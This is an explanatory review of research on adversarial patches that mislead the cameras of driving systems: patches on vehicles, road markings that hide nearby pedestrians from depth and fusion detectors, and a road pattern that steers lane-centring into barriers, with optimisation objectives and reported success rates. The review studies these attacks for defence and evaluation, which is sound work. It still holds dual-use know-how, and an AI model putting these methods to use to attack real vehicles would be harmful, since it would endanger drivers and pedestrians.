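# Obstacle-independent adversarial patches against driving perception in multi-object traffic

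## What an obstacle-independent patch is and what it attacks

An adversarial patch is a bounded visible pattern optimised to make a vision model give wrong outputs. The earliest patches fooled image classifiers. Much of the later research concerns road vehicles, because some cars use cameras to brake and steer, and those cameras record surfaces that anyone can reach.

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian crossing where one pedestrian wears an adversarial patch on their coat. The car's software may place that pedestrian too far away or miss them altogether, but the patch has little effect on anyone else, and its effect ends when the pedestrian leaves. This is an obstacle-attached patch, because it sits on the object whose detection or estimated distance it changes. *Beware of Road Markings* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls a patch obstacle-independent when it lies away from the objects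 it affects, for example on the road. The attacker does not know which pedestrians, cyclists or vehicles will be there when the car arrives, so they optimise the patch to work on objects they have not seen in advance.

### From the camera image to the brakes

A driving system performs several perception tasks between receiving an image and braking. 2D detection draws a box around each object in the image and names its class. 3D detection estimates each object's position, size and heading in the space around the car. A bird's-eye-view (BEV) detector does this by first converting camera images, sometimes with lidar, into a top-down map. Monocular depth estimation predicts the distance of every pixel from a single camera image. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel as road, pavement, vehicle and so on. The planning software relies on these outputs to determine what is ahead, how far away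 it is and where the car may drive. One pattern can disturb more than one task. For example, *Adversarial Manhole* (Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues, 2024) attacked depth estimation and segmentation together. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) also identifies traffic-sign recognition, trajectory prediction and localisation as vulnerable.

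Errors in one stage of this chain carry into the next. *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A depth network assigned a distance to every pixel, and a projection turned those distances into a cloud of 3D points, called pseudo-lidar because it imitates a laser scanner's output. A 3D detector, PointPillars, then searched the cloud for vehicles. A patch on the vehicle made the depth map wrong, so the points no longer had the shape of a car and the detector missed the vehicle.

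A depth error that makes an obstacle seem farther away than it is may delay braking, while one that makes it seem too near can cause the car to brake unnecessarily ("phantom braking"). Liu and colleagues consider delayed braking more dangerous and concentrate on it.

### The patch as an optimisation problem

Write $x$ for a camera image, $f$ for the model and $\delta$ for the pattern. A mask $m$ has the value 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else. In the formulation of Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, slightly simplified here, the attacker looks for

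$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x\odot(1-m)+\delta\odot m)\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the expression in the inner brackets is the original image with the patch pasted in. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model's output is what the attacker wants, such as no pedestrian detected or a large distance. The computer repeatedly calculates how the loss would change with each pixel of the patch and adjusts the pixels to reduce it. The model's weights stay fixed.

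A patch can contain any colour that an image can hold, but only inside the mask, whereas an ordinary adversarial example changes the whole image too faintly to notice. Saha and colleagues point out that a patched image is therefore far from the original in pixel terms, so defences that assume a small distance between the two don't apply to patches.

Computing those pixel changes requires the model's gradients, so this is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the victim model. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or optimises the pattern on another network and hopes that it still works on the target. Liu and colleagues assume white-box access, as did the earlier depth attacks they build on. They argue that this is plausible because an attacker could reverse-engineer a vehicle of the same make, but their experiments used published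 research networks, and they did not extract a model from a production car.

### How pixels in one place change the output in another

A patch placed away from a pedestrian can help an attacker only because modern networks don't examine each pedestrian in isolation. In a convolutional network, each output depends on a region of the input called its receptive field, and a pixel outside that region cannot affect the output. Stacking layers and reducing resolution between them enlarge the region. Saha and colleagues note that in the YOLO family of detectors, which process the whole image in a single pass, the receptive field of each final output spans the entire image.

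A pixel can have a path to the output without having much influence over it. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how strongly an output responds to a small change in each input pixel. Pixels at the centre of the receptive field reach the output through more routes than pixels at the edge, so influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. In their simplified analysis, the theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the region of real influence grows only with the square root of that number. In a convolutional network, a patch should therefore affect objects close to it in the image more than objects far from it. In vision transformers, by contrast, self-attention layers let every part of the image exchange information with every other part, so the receptive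 field is global without a long stack of convolutions.

Training then gives the network a reason to use the connection. Cars stand on roads, pedestrians appear near kerbs, and a model that draws on these regularities scores better on ordinary images. van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, found a particularly clear case in MonoDepth, an early depth network. Two cues could reveal how far away a car is: its apparent size, or the height in the image at which it meets the ground. On flat ground the second cue gives

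$$Z=\frac{f\,Y}{y}$$

where $Z$ is the distance, $f$ now stands for the camera's focal length, $Y$ is the camera's height above the road and $y$ is how far below the horizon the contact point appears. Halve $y$ and the distance doubles. The two researchers pasted cars into street scenes and varied one cue at a time. When they moved a car up the image without shrinking it, the network still produced a sensible distance, a little too large and with more scatter. When they shrank the car and left its contact point in place, the predicted distance did not change.

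MonoDepth also needed a strong edge where the object met the ground, and a fridge or a dog pasted into the road could disappear into the flat road surface in the depth map. Part of the evidence for an obstacle's distance therefore lies at its boundary with the road, where a pattern could alter it without touching the obstacle. MonoDepth is one older network, and van Dijk and de Croon left open whether others behave the same way. Liu and colleagues later found a related dependence on the road in eight newer depth networks, which led them to disguise their patch as a road marking.

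### Averaging over what the attacker cannot know

A pattern optimised for one photograph tends to fail on others. The standard remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EoT), which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced for image classifiers. EoT optimises the average result over a distribution of views, lighting conditions and camera noise, drawing fresh random samples at each step. The paper's best-known object is a 3D-printed turtle, which an ImageNet classifier of the time labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints and classified correctly in two.

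For traffic, the same idea extends from views to the contents of the scene. Let $I(s,o,t,\delta)$ be the image that results from a scene $s$, an obstacle $o$, viewing conditions $t$ and the patch. The attacker then solves

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,\,o,\,t}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(I(s,o,t,\delta))\big)\big]$$

The optimised patch depends on which of the three quantities vary. If $o$ is always the same hatchback, the optimisation can settle on a pattern that works only with that hatchback's paint and shape. When $o$ changes from sample to sample, a detail that helps with a single obstacle improves only one term in the average, so the optimisation favours patterns that lower the loss for most obstacles.

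Athalye and colleagues report that averaging over a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. A patch of fixed size can't grow, so covering more obstacles would presumably weaken its effect on each one. A good average can also hide failures. Across 200 simulated 3D objects, the mean share of views classified as the attacker intended was 83.4%, but the share was far lower for some objects.

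### Across obstacles, scenes or models

The expectation also helps separate three claims that papers often conflate. A patch may generalise across obstacles, working on a pedestrian or van absent from the optimisation; across scenes, working on other streets and backgrounds; or across models, working on networks whose gradients the attacker never used. All three are called transfer, so the term is ambiguous unless a paper specifies which one it means.

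Cheng and colleagues optimized their patch over random scenes while keeping the object fixed. Their attack is "universal and scene-independent", as they describe it, but only for that one known object. Liu and colleagues instead optimized their road patch over random obstacles, keeping the scene and the patch's position in it fixed. Their patches carried over to other types of obstacle but hardly at all to other depth networks. Neither objective averages over models, so neither gives grounds to expect a patch to transfer between them.

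Several papers use terms that sound like obstacle independence but mean something else. Saha and colleagues call a patch "universal" if it suppresses a chosen object category in images it was not optimised on. Cheng and colleagues call their attack generic because the same procedure can produce a new patch for a barrier or a pedestrian. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks Against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng et al., 2024) describes a texture as agnostic to model types, meaning models of car.

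### What counts as success

The two main forms of attack on detectors are hiding attacks, which make the detector miss real objects, and creation attacks, which make it report objects that are not there. Depth attacks don't fit either category exactly. They can leave the obstacle in the depth map at the wrong distance, though a large enough error may hide it from a downstream detector.

The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). It combines precision (the share of the detector's boxes that correspond to real objects) and recall (the share of real objects that it finds) for each object class, then averages over the classes. Both missed objects and false detections lower mAP. Saha and colleagues observe that a patch could lower the score by producing many false boxes on top of itself, even if the detector still found every real pedestrian. They therefore discarded false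 detections at the patch's location before scoring their attack.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated failure criterion, which differs between papers. Cheng and colleagues count a success when the 3D detector detects the unpatched vehicle but misses the patched one. Suryanto and colleagues report a 96% success rate for segmentation, which doesn't produce bounding boxes, so their rate measures a different kind of failure.

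Depth attacks can be measured by mean depth error in metres. But many depth networks output only relative distances on their own scale, and for these Liu and colleagues use the mean relative shift ratio, which is the change in an obstacle's predicted depth divided by its predicted depth before the attack. A ratio of 0 means the prediction hasn't changed, and 1 means the predicted distance has doubled.

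### The obstacle-attached baseline

The attack by Cheng and colleagues is a useful reference point because they tested it on a real vehicle on the road. Earlier, in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020) had designed printed patches to change the estimated depth only around the patch. Cheng and colleagues instead computed the loss over every pixel of the object. In their comparison, this enlarged the affected part of the vehicle more than two and a half times without enlarging the patch.

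The attack targeted three depth networks in 100 street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset, with the object 7 m from the camera. A patch covering one ninth of a vehicle's rear shifted the vehicle's predicted distance by 16.84 m on Monodepth2, 15.23 m on DepthHints and 6.31 m on Manydepth. The effect was smaller on a traffic barrier, down to 3.57 m on Manydepth. PointPillars then missed the patched vehicle in 93% to 98% of scenes, depending on the depth network. The error on Monodepth2 stayed above 3 m at distances from 7 to 35 m, and using EoT increased that error by about 40%.

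For the field test, they drove three routes with the patch on a real car and three without. With the patch, the mean depth error rose from 0.64 m to 7.77 m. The detector found the clean car in 90.70% of 1,291 frames and the patched car in 5.16% of 1,278. On each route, it detected the patched car in no more than 10% of frames. This is strong evidence that a small patch can still work in real light and movement. It is weaker evidence about collisions, because the team scored frames from recorded video and no planner acted on the errors.

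Later obstacle-attached attacks reported larger effects. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *APARATE*, claimed a mean error of more than 14 m and an effect on up to 99% of the targeted region. *Physical adversarial attack on monocular depth estimation* (2024) reports an average of 18 m, again with a patch of one ninth of the area. Zheng et al. used a texture on the vehicle's body instead of a flat patch and measured errors above 10 m on physical vehicle models. The rankings deserve some caution because Guesmi and colleagues re-created the 2022 patch and concluded that it affected only a small part of the object, whereas Cheng and colleagues had measured shifts of at least 10 m over 65% of the vehicle. The re-creation dropped the camouflage and used the same optimisation settings for all the patches, which may explain some of the difference.

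All of these attacks still need the pattern to be on the obstacle. When Liu and colleagues ran the 2022 method themselves, its mean relative shift ratio was 1.019 with one car in the scene, which roughly doubles the predicted distance. With three pedestrians, the ratio was 0.136. The comparison changed both the kind and the number of obstacles, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the number. Some drop is to be expected, because the 2022 method's loss covers only pixels on the patched object.

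## Early patches that affected objects they did not touch

Several years before Cheng and colleagues attached their patch to a car, researchers found that a patch could suppress 2D detections of objects elsewhere in the image. They tested detectors from 2015 to 2018 on everyday photographs, so their scores are outdated, but later road patches also exploit detectors' reliance on context.

### Suppressing detections across an image

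A patch that Brown and colleagues at Google published in 2017 made several image classifiers output "toaster" whenever it was in view. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this patch on the detector Faster R-CNN, which still recognised every object correctly. A classifier outputs one label per image, but Faster R-CNN evaluates about 20,000 candidate regions, far more than the 2017 patch could affect.

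Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain objects, then classifies them. The DPatch attack targets the proposals. During optimisation, the team replaced the correct labels with false ones that marked the patch as the only object in the image, then adjusted the patch until the detector's output approached those labels. In their experiments, the proposed regions were spread across the image without the patch but gathered around it once it was added. The same thing happened in YOLO, which predicts boxes for each cell of a grid.

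On the Pascal VOC 2007 photographs, a patch in the top-left corner lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.10% to 2.90%. YOLO's mAP without a patch was 65.70%. According to the paper's abstract, both detectors fell below 1%, but the detailed results don't quite support this. A second patch, with "tv" as its target class, did lower Faster R-CNN's mAP to 0.98%. For YOLO, the table gives a mean of 0.00%, but the scores for the 20 object classes in the same row average about 3.4%. The target class also mattered a good deal, since a patch targeting "boat" left Faster R-CNN's mAP at 33.50%.

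Liu, Yang and colleagues reported strong transfer across models. A patch optimised on Faster R-CNN lowered YOLO to 0.02%, below the 1.85% from a targeted patch optimised on YOLO itself. Transfer across datasets was weaker. A patch optimised on COCO left the two Pascal VOC detectors at 28.00% and 24.34%.

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found that the DPatch optimisation never restricted pixels to valid image values. Nobody could print the resulting patches, so these scores are poor evidence about physical patches. Lee and Kolter added the restriction and repeated the attack on a newer detector, YOLOv3, using COCO 2014. The DPatch method then lowered mAP only from 40.9% to 26.8%.

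They suspected that the false ground-truth labels were the problem. A detector can match these labels fairly well by detecting the patch with high confidence while still detecting everything else. Their own method used no false labels and instead increased the detector's ordinary error on the real objects, so every object the detector still found counted against the patch. They used EoT to average over images, positions, sizes, angles and brightness. With the patch at random places in the image, mAP fell from 40.9% to 7.2%.

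Those two figures apply at YOLOv3's default confidence threshold for real-time use, which discards boxes scoring below 0.5. At the lowest threshold tested, the score fell from 55.4% to 13.8%. The abstract's claim that a patch can suppress "virtually all the detected objects" is somewhat overstated. People kept the highest score at the 0.5 threshold (23.06%) and cars at the lower thresholds, so the most resistant classes were also the ones that matter most to a driver. Because the patch was placed at random, it must sometimes have covered part of an object, so the 7.2% reflects both ordinary obstruction and the patch's effect on objects it did not touch.

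Lee and Kolter also printed the patch and held it in front of a webcam. It suppressed detections of objects it didn't overlap, including moving ones, as long as the patch stayed still. It had less effect on objects farther away, and it failed on those the detector had found with enough confidence. Lee and Kolter gave no success rate for this test. They suggested that a sign on the pavement might hide all the pedestrians and cars in a scene from an autonomous car, but did not try it in traffic.

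### Separating context from overlap

*Suppress with a Patch* (2022) describes DPatch's corner position as a deliberate way to avoid overlapping the objects. But when Saha and colleagues reserved an area somewhat larger than DPatch, though less than 6% of the image, in the top-left corner of the Pascal VOC photographs, a person overlapped it in 811 of the 2,097 images containing people.

They removed those images and did the same for each of the other object classes. They optimised the patch to lower only the probability of the chosen class, not the detector's estimate of whether any object was present. They also discarded false detections at the patch, so any fall in the score had to come from real objects the patch did not touch.

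A separate patch for each image reduced YOLOv2's mAP from 76.04% to 55.42%. A plain white patch and a patch of random noise left it at 76.33% and 76.20%, so an unfamiliar square in the corner was not enough to disturb the detector. The team then optimised one patch per class on half of the images and tested it on the other half, where mAP fell by nearly the same amount, from 76.85% to 56.24%.

The drop varied widely between classes. The score for aeroplanes fell from 79.25% to 29.66% and for trains from 87.59% to 42.07%, but the score for dining tables barely changed. Cars lost about 19 points and people about 10. On street scenes from KITTI, car detection fell from 59.0% to 31.8% and person detection from 51.7% to 34.2%.

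These drops are smaller than Lee and Kolter's, but they are better evidence that a detector's use of context is a weakness. The controls rule out obstruction and distraction as causes, and the patch did not affect a version of YOLOv2 with a smaller receptive field, though that version had lower baseline accuracy.

The KITTI test was still very different from real driving. The patch occupied the same pixels in the top-left corner of every image, usually above the traffic. A real pattern on a road or wall would grow, move and change shape in the camera image as the car approached, and on the road it would appear at a steep angle. None of the three teams modelled this. They also scored each image separately, so their results can't show whether a pedestrian would stay undetected long enough to affect braking. Because a 2D box contains no distance, a patch in these experiments could make a car's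 box disappear or change its label, but it could not make the car appear farther away.

### The road surface as an attack surface

Attacks using the road surface first targeted steering. In 2019, researchers at Tencent put white stickers on a road without lane lines, and Tesla's Autopilot followed them as if they marked a lane. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, a paper for USENIX Security 2021, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) studied roads with lane lines, where carmakers intend such systems to work.

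Automated lane centring uses a network to find the lane lines in the camera image, plots a path midway between them, and steers the car along that path. The Dirty Road Patch covers part of the lane with a pattern resembling a stained road repair. The network then outputs lane lines that bend to one side, and the car follows them.

The controller limits how quickly the steering angle can change, so at 72 km/h an error in one frame moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 mm. The attack therefore has to succeed over many consecutive frames, even as the car's swerve changes what the camera records. Sato and colleagues used a model of the car's motion to predict each new position and generate the matching view, then optimised the patch over the whole sequence. The steering controller had no usable gradients, so their loss measured how far the detected lane bent.

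Over an area 36 m long, patches made by applying Expectation over Transformation (EoT) to single frames succeeded in 50% of scenarios, while the motion-based patches succeeded in all of them. Over 12 m, the EoT patches never succeeded, and the motion-based patches succeeded in 66.25% of scenarios. EoT averages over views as if they were independent, but once the car reacts to the patch, each view depends on the earlier ones.

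The team attacked OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, using a version with a lane-detection model released in December 2019. They inserted patches digitally into 40 clips of real driving and attacked each clip to the left and to the right. An attack succeeded if it pushed the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, which the team took as an average driver's reaction time. At least 97.5% of attacks succeeded, in 0.9 seconds on average. In a preliminary study, *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), the shortest time had been 1.3 seconds. Attacks transferred between three versions of OpenPilot's lane-detection network with an average success rate of 63%. The team could not test any other manufacturer's system.

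The collision tests took place in a driving simulator, with a concrete barrier beside a highway lane in one setting and an oncoming truck on a local road in the other. The car started from 18 positions in each setting, ten times from each, and hit the barrier or the truck every time. The simulated patch was 70 m long, about twice as long as the longest patch in the recorded-driving tests.

The team printed a road and patch at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's own camera at them. The system output a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, close to the intended 23.4°. They then drove a Toyota Camry past cardboard boxes while feeding it false lane-detection outputs recorded in the simulator. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs and in none of the ten control runs. Its automatic emergency braking never activated, and its collision warning sounded in only five runs, on average less than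 half a second before impact. The Camry runs are good evidence of what happens after lane detection fails. However, the team did not put a patch on a real road, so the claim that a full-size patch would cause that failure outdoors is an inference from the miniature test.

The simulated car hit the truck because it steered into the truck's path, though such collisions are easy to mistake for failures to see an obstacle. Sato and colleagues had not optimised the patch to hide the truck or alter its perceived distance. They chose free-flowing traffic with at least five seconds of clear road ahead, so there was no vehicle close in front for a patch to conceal. The patch is also, in a sense, attached to its target, because it lies on the lane whose perceived shape it distorts. The useful finding for later attacks on obstacle perception was that a flat pattern on the road could keep its effect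 over many consecutive views as a car approached.

### A screen on one car and a sign elsewhere

In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023) separated the patch from its target and let both move relative to the camera. Two small robot cars approached an intersection with a traffic sign. One carried a seven-inch screen on its side, and the team optimised the pattern it displayed so that the other car's detector would classify the sign as a stop sign. The other car would then stop, and the first could cross ahead of it.

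A car with lidar could reject a stop sign that appeared in empty space. The objective therefore multiplied together the probability of "stop sign", the confidence that an object was present, and the overlap between the false box and the real sign's box. The product is high only if the detector reports a stop sign where a real sign stands.

Chahe and colleagues found that the parts of the image that most influenced the detector shifted as the objects moved. So they optimised a separate pattern for each of three distance ranges and switched between the patterns on the screen. For each sign, the table gives the share of about 1,000 frames in which the detector reported a stop sign with a confidence above 0.5.

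| Real sign | Screen, pattern changes with distance | Screen, one fixed pattern | Printed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 39.9% | 30.0% | 1.3% |
| Turn | 27.4% | 22.1% | 3.0% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 18.0% | 15.2% | 2.0% |

The detector made none of these errors when the screen showed no patch. Switching patterns helped the attack, but the choice between screen and paper mattered much more. Even on the screen, the attack depended on a small extra network that modelled how the camera records the display's colours. Patterns optimised without that network worked in simulation but failed completely on the real screen.

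The percentages count frames, so they don't give the share of crossings in which the victim stopped. The attack was white-box, against a YOLOv5 detector that the team had fine-tuned on about 1,800 of its own images. It also was not fully obstacle-independent because, although the patch was away from the sign, the attackers knew which sign they were targeting and had recorded data of the cars and the sign from the intersection.

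### Patterns around a vehicle, seen from above

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, June 2026) compared a pattern on a vehicle with a pattern beside it. The first covered part of the roof, and the second consisted of strips on the ground around three sides of the vehicle. Both were tested on YOLOv3, an eight-year-old detector that Woo and Lee had adapted to overhead images of cars.

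In digital tests, the strips reduced the detector's confidence that an object was present by 85.51% on average, compared with 72.59% for the roof pattern. Woo and Lee concluded from this that the surrounding pattern was stronger. By mAP, however, the roof pattern was slightly stronger, lowering the score from 56.22% to 5.98%, while the strips lowered it to 7.46%. With strips on only two sides, confidence fell by 67.43%, less than with the roof pattern.

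Unoptimised random strips lowered mAP to 27.28%, so more than half of the total fall came from having any busy pattern around the car. In Saha and colleagues' test, by contrast, random noise in a distant corner had no effect on YOLOv2. Optimisation made a clearer difference to the confidence score, which random strips reduced by only 20.65%.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes a patch that suppressed the detection of some neighbouring objects when the researchers added it digitally. They then fixed a printed version to the roof of a Jeep and filmed it from a drone, but found no frame in which it worked.

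Woo and Lee report more success, but with the order reversed, as the roof pattern was stronger than the strips. They divided the detector's mean confidence with the printed pattern by its mean confidence without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. On a side street, seen from about 40 m up, the roof pattern gave ratios between 0.197 and 0.343. The strips gave 0.429 for one car and 0.748 for another. For parked cars in sunlight, the only condition with results for both patterns, the roof pattern's ratios were 0.251 and 0.285. The caption cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so it is unclear whether the measurements are new.

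Woo and Lee suggest alignment as the explanation. A roof pattern stays in the same position on the car from frame to frame. The effect of the strips depends on their position relative to the car, and small placement errors, a different camera angle or partial obstruction can change that alignment. Woo and Lee did not isolate any of these causes, and their physical results for the strips include no moving vehicles.

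## Road patches that hide nearby objects from camera-lidar detectors

The detectors in these early experiments used only camera images. Many self-driving cars also carry lidar, which times laser pulses to measure distance and records the surroundings as a cloud of 3D points. A flat print on the road changes the camera image but not the lidar points from a nearby pedestrian. Researchers have therefore often regarded fusion, which combines both sensors in one detector, as a defence against adversarial patches.

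Evidence was mixed on whether sensor fusion protects against an attack on one sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* reports that, in 2D detection, fusion networks usually withstood such attacks better than single-sensor networks did. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* reports that an attack on one input could override correct information from several unaltered inputs. These findings are compatible, since a fusion detector may withstand attacks better than a camera-only detector and still fail.

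In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, an ICLR 2024 paper, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked 3D detectors through the camera alone. They tested six fusion detectors and one camera-only detector, BEVFormer, all published in 2021 or 2022. A patch on the road greatly reduced the performance of two fusion detectors but hardly affected the other five models.

### How a detector combines the two sensors

The two detectors that failed come from separate papers, both called *BEVFusion*. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) described the one now known as BEVFusion-MIT, and Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022) described BEVFusion-PKU, named after Peking University. Each detector converts camera and lidar data into features on the same top-down grid before detecting objects.

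Lidar features have 3D positions, so a network only has to flatten them onto the grid. Camera features are harder to place because a pixel has a direction but no distance. For each pixel, BEVFusion-MIT predicts the probability of each distance from 1 to 60 m, in half-metre steps. It then copies the pixel's features to each of those points along the line of sight, scaled by the point's probability. Each grid cell collects the features that land in it. The detector joins the camera and lidar features cell by cell, and convolution layers mix neighbouring cells, partly to correct for errors in the predicted distances.

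BEVFusion-PKU adds another step. If $F$ is the combined map, the final map is

$$F_{\text{fused}}=\sigma\big(W f_{\text{avg}}(F)\big)\cdot F$$

where $f_{\text{avg}}$ averages each feature channel over the whole grid, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The detector multiplies each channel by its resulting weight in every cell. In principle, then, a strong disturbance in one place could change the features everywhere, although Cheng and colleagues did not test how much this step contributed to their attack.

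Other detectors use images more selectively. *TransFusion* (2022) first finds candidate objects in the lidar data, then uses a learned "soft association" to determine where in the images to take information from and what to take. An empty stretch of road should be less able to influence this kind of detector.

To show how a camera attack can succeed while the lidar data are clean, Cheng and colleagues reduced fusion to a single layer. Let $a_j$ be the image features, $b_k$ the lidar features, and $w_{ij}$ and $v_{ik}$ the learned weights. Each fused feature is then

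$$c_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j+\sum_k v_{ik}\,b_k$$

If a patch changes $a_1$ by $\Delta$, the fused feature becomes $c_i+w_{i1}\Delta$. The lidar terms are still correct, but they don't cancel the error, because the layer adds the two sources regardless of whether they agree. The damage depends on the weights, and if $w_{i1}$ is zero for every $i$, the patch has no effect through that feature. A real network has millions of weights, so the team needed an experiment to find which parts of an image could do harm.

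### The sensitivity mask

They could have optimised a separate patch for every small area of the image and recorded how much each one lowered the detection scores, but this would have taken far too long. Instead, they optimised a pattern $\delta$ as large as the image together with a mask $M$, whose values between 0 and 1 set how much of the pattern replaces the image at each point:

$$x'=x\odot(1-M)+\delta\odot M$$

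$$\min_{\delta,\,M}\ \operatorname{MSE}\big(f(x',l),0\big)+\lambda\,\operatorname{MSE}(M,0)$$

Here $l$ is the unaltered lidar data, $f$ gives the confidence scores of the detected objects, and MSE is the mean squared difference from zero. The first loss falls as the scores drop, which favours covering more of the image, while the second falls as the mask fades, which favours covering less. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. After many rounds of adjustment, the mask remains bright only where the pattern lowers the scores enough to offset the increase in the second loss.

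Cheng and colleagues then compared the mask's average brightness inside and outside the boxes of detected objects across ten scenes. They called a model object-sensitive if the mask was more than three times as bright inside the boxes, and globally sensitive otherwise. The two BEVFusion detectors were globally sensitive, while TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR, PointAugmenting and BEVFormer were object-sensitive. A different cut-off could change the classification of models with ratios near three.

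This sensitivity mask resembles an ordinary saliency map, but it marks places where an attacker could add false evidence. Saliency methods summarise where a network "looks" for evidence for its predictions, according to Fong (2017) in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. Some of them also learn a mask by balancing two losses. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) describes one, called MASK, which replaces as little of the image as possible with random noise while making the predicted class much less probable. Because noise destroys evidence, MASK marks the pixels that the prediction depends on. The sensitivity mask instead fills the selected areas with a pattern optimised to mislead, so it can mark a bare patch of tarmac even if that patch is useless for recognising a pedestrian.

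The optimisation can alter the whole image at once, so a bright area might matter only in combination with others. To check this, the team placed small patches, each optimised for one image, on the road and on pedestrians in a single scene. On DeepInteraction, the road patch had almost no effect, and the patches on pedestrians hid little beyond the people they covered. On BEVFusion-PKU, patches in either position also hid surrounding objects. These results agree with the masks, but they cover only two models and one scene.

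The cause of the difference is less certain, and two explanations could both be right. One is that both BEVFusion detectors process images with a transformer, whose attention layers link distant parts of the image. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional image network, its sensitive areas shrank towards the objects. The other is that BEVFusion uses camera features to propose objects, whereas TransFusion uses only lidar at that stage. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, blamed this difference in fusion design when they also found BEVFusion weaker than TransFusion after perturbing only the images.

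### One road patch at one traffic light

Cheng and colleagues call the road patch a scene-oriented attack. This hiding attack is obstacle-independent because its loss covers every object detected in the scene, regardless of type or position. The data came from nuScenes, a dataset recorded by cars with six cameras and a lidar. In the chosen clip, the recording car waits at a traffic light while the traffic around it changes. The team optimised a patch for each detector on the first 245 frames and tested it on the remaining 245. In each frame, they drew the patch on the road ahead in the front camera's perspective and left the lidar data unchanged. They also applied EoT across the frames and changes in colour and brightness.

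The table gives mAP over seven object classes and the average precision for pedestrians alone.

| Detector | Sensitivity | mAP without patch | mAP with patch | Pedestrians without patch | Pedestrians with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | Global | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.990 | 0.242 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | Global | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.989 | 0.337 |
| TransFusion | Object | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
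| DeepInteraction | Object | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| UVTR | Object | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| PointAugmenting | Object | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | Object | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.605 |

BEVFusion-PKU lost 57% of its mAP, falling from 0.824 to 0.353, and BEVFusion-MIT lost 38%. The abstract reports only the larger drop. Pedestrians were among the worst-affected classes on both detectors. On BEVFusion-PKU, average precision for cars fell from 0.453 to 0.136, but buses and bicycles kept more than half of their original scores.

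The loss is surprisingly large given how little the camera normally adds. On the full nuScenes validation set, Liang and colleagues report an mAP of 64.9% for their detector with lidar alone and 67.9% with both sensors, a gain of three percentage points. A patch in front of the camera removed 47 points at the traffic light. The gain and the loss were measured on different test data, but a lidar-only detector would probably have done better than the fused one in the patched scene.

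The road patch hardly affected BEVFormer, a camera-only detector, so having clean lidar data did not determine which detectors resisted the attack. This result applies only to hiding attacks. In later research, road posters made BEVFormer report vehicles that were not there. The team pasted the patch over the image without checking what stood in front of it, so in some frames it may have covered a pedestrian's legs. If such overlap were an important cause of the losses, BEVFormer should have suffered from it too.

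The test is narrow in other ways. The second half of the clip directly follows the first, at the same traffic light and from the same camera position, so a vehicle that waited throughout would appear in both halves. Cheng and colleagues say that the patch also hides objects absent during optimisation, but the scores do not separate these objects from the rest. The clip was also unusually easy. BEVFusion-PKU scored well above its average for the whole dataset, and its perfect score for buses suggests that there were very few of them. The paper describes its 375 test frames as covering diverse roads and times of day, but that number equals the number of frames in the second halves of two clips, one for the road patch and one for a patch on a vehicle.

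This experiment covers transfer across obstacles but not the other two kinds of transfer. The team optimised each patch for the detector it attacked and the scene in which they tested it. They assumed that the attacker has white-box access to the detector and has already recorded video and lidar data at the chosen place.

### The same detectors with a patch on a vehicle

An object-oriented attack, the paper's name for a patch attached to the obstacle, worked on a wider range of detectors. Cheng and colleagues used a 260-frame clip in which one vehicle drives ahead of the recording car, again optimising the patch on the first half and testing it on the second. The patch covered about a ninth of the vehicle's rear. Averaged over the six fusion detectors, the vehicle's confidence score fell from 0.728 to 0.156. The mean score on every model was below 0.3, the team's threshold for detection.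 The mAP for other objects stayed at about 0.95.

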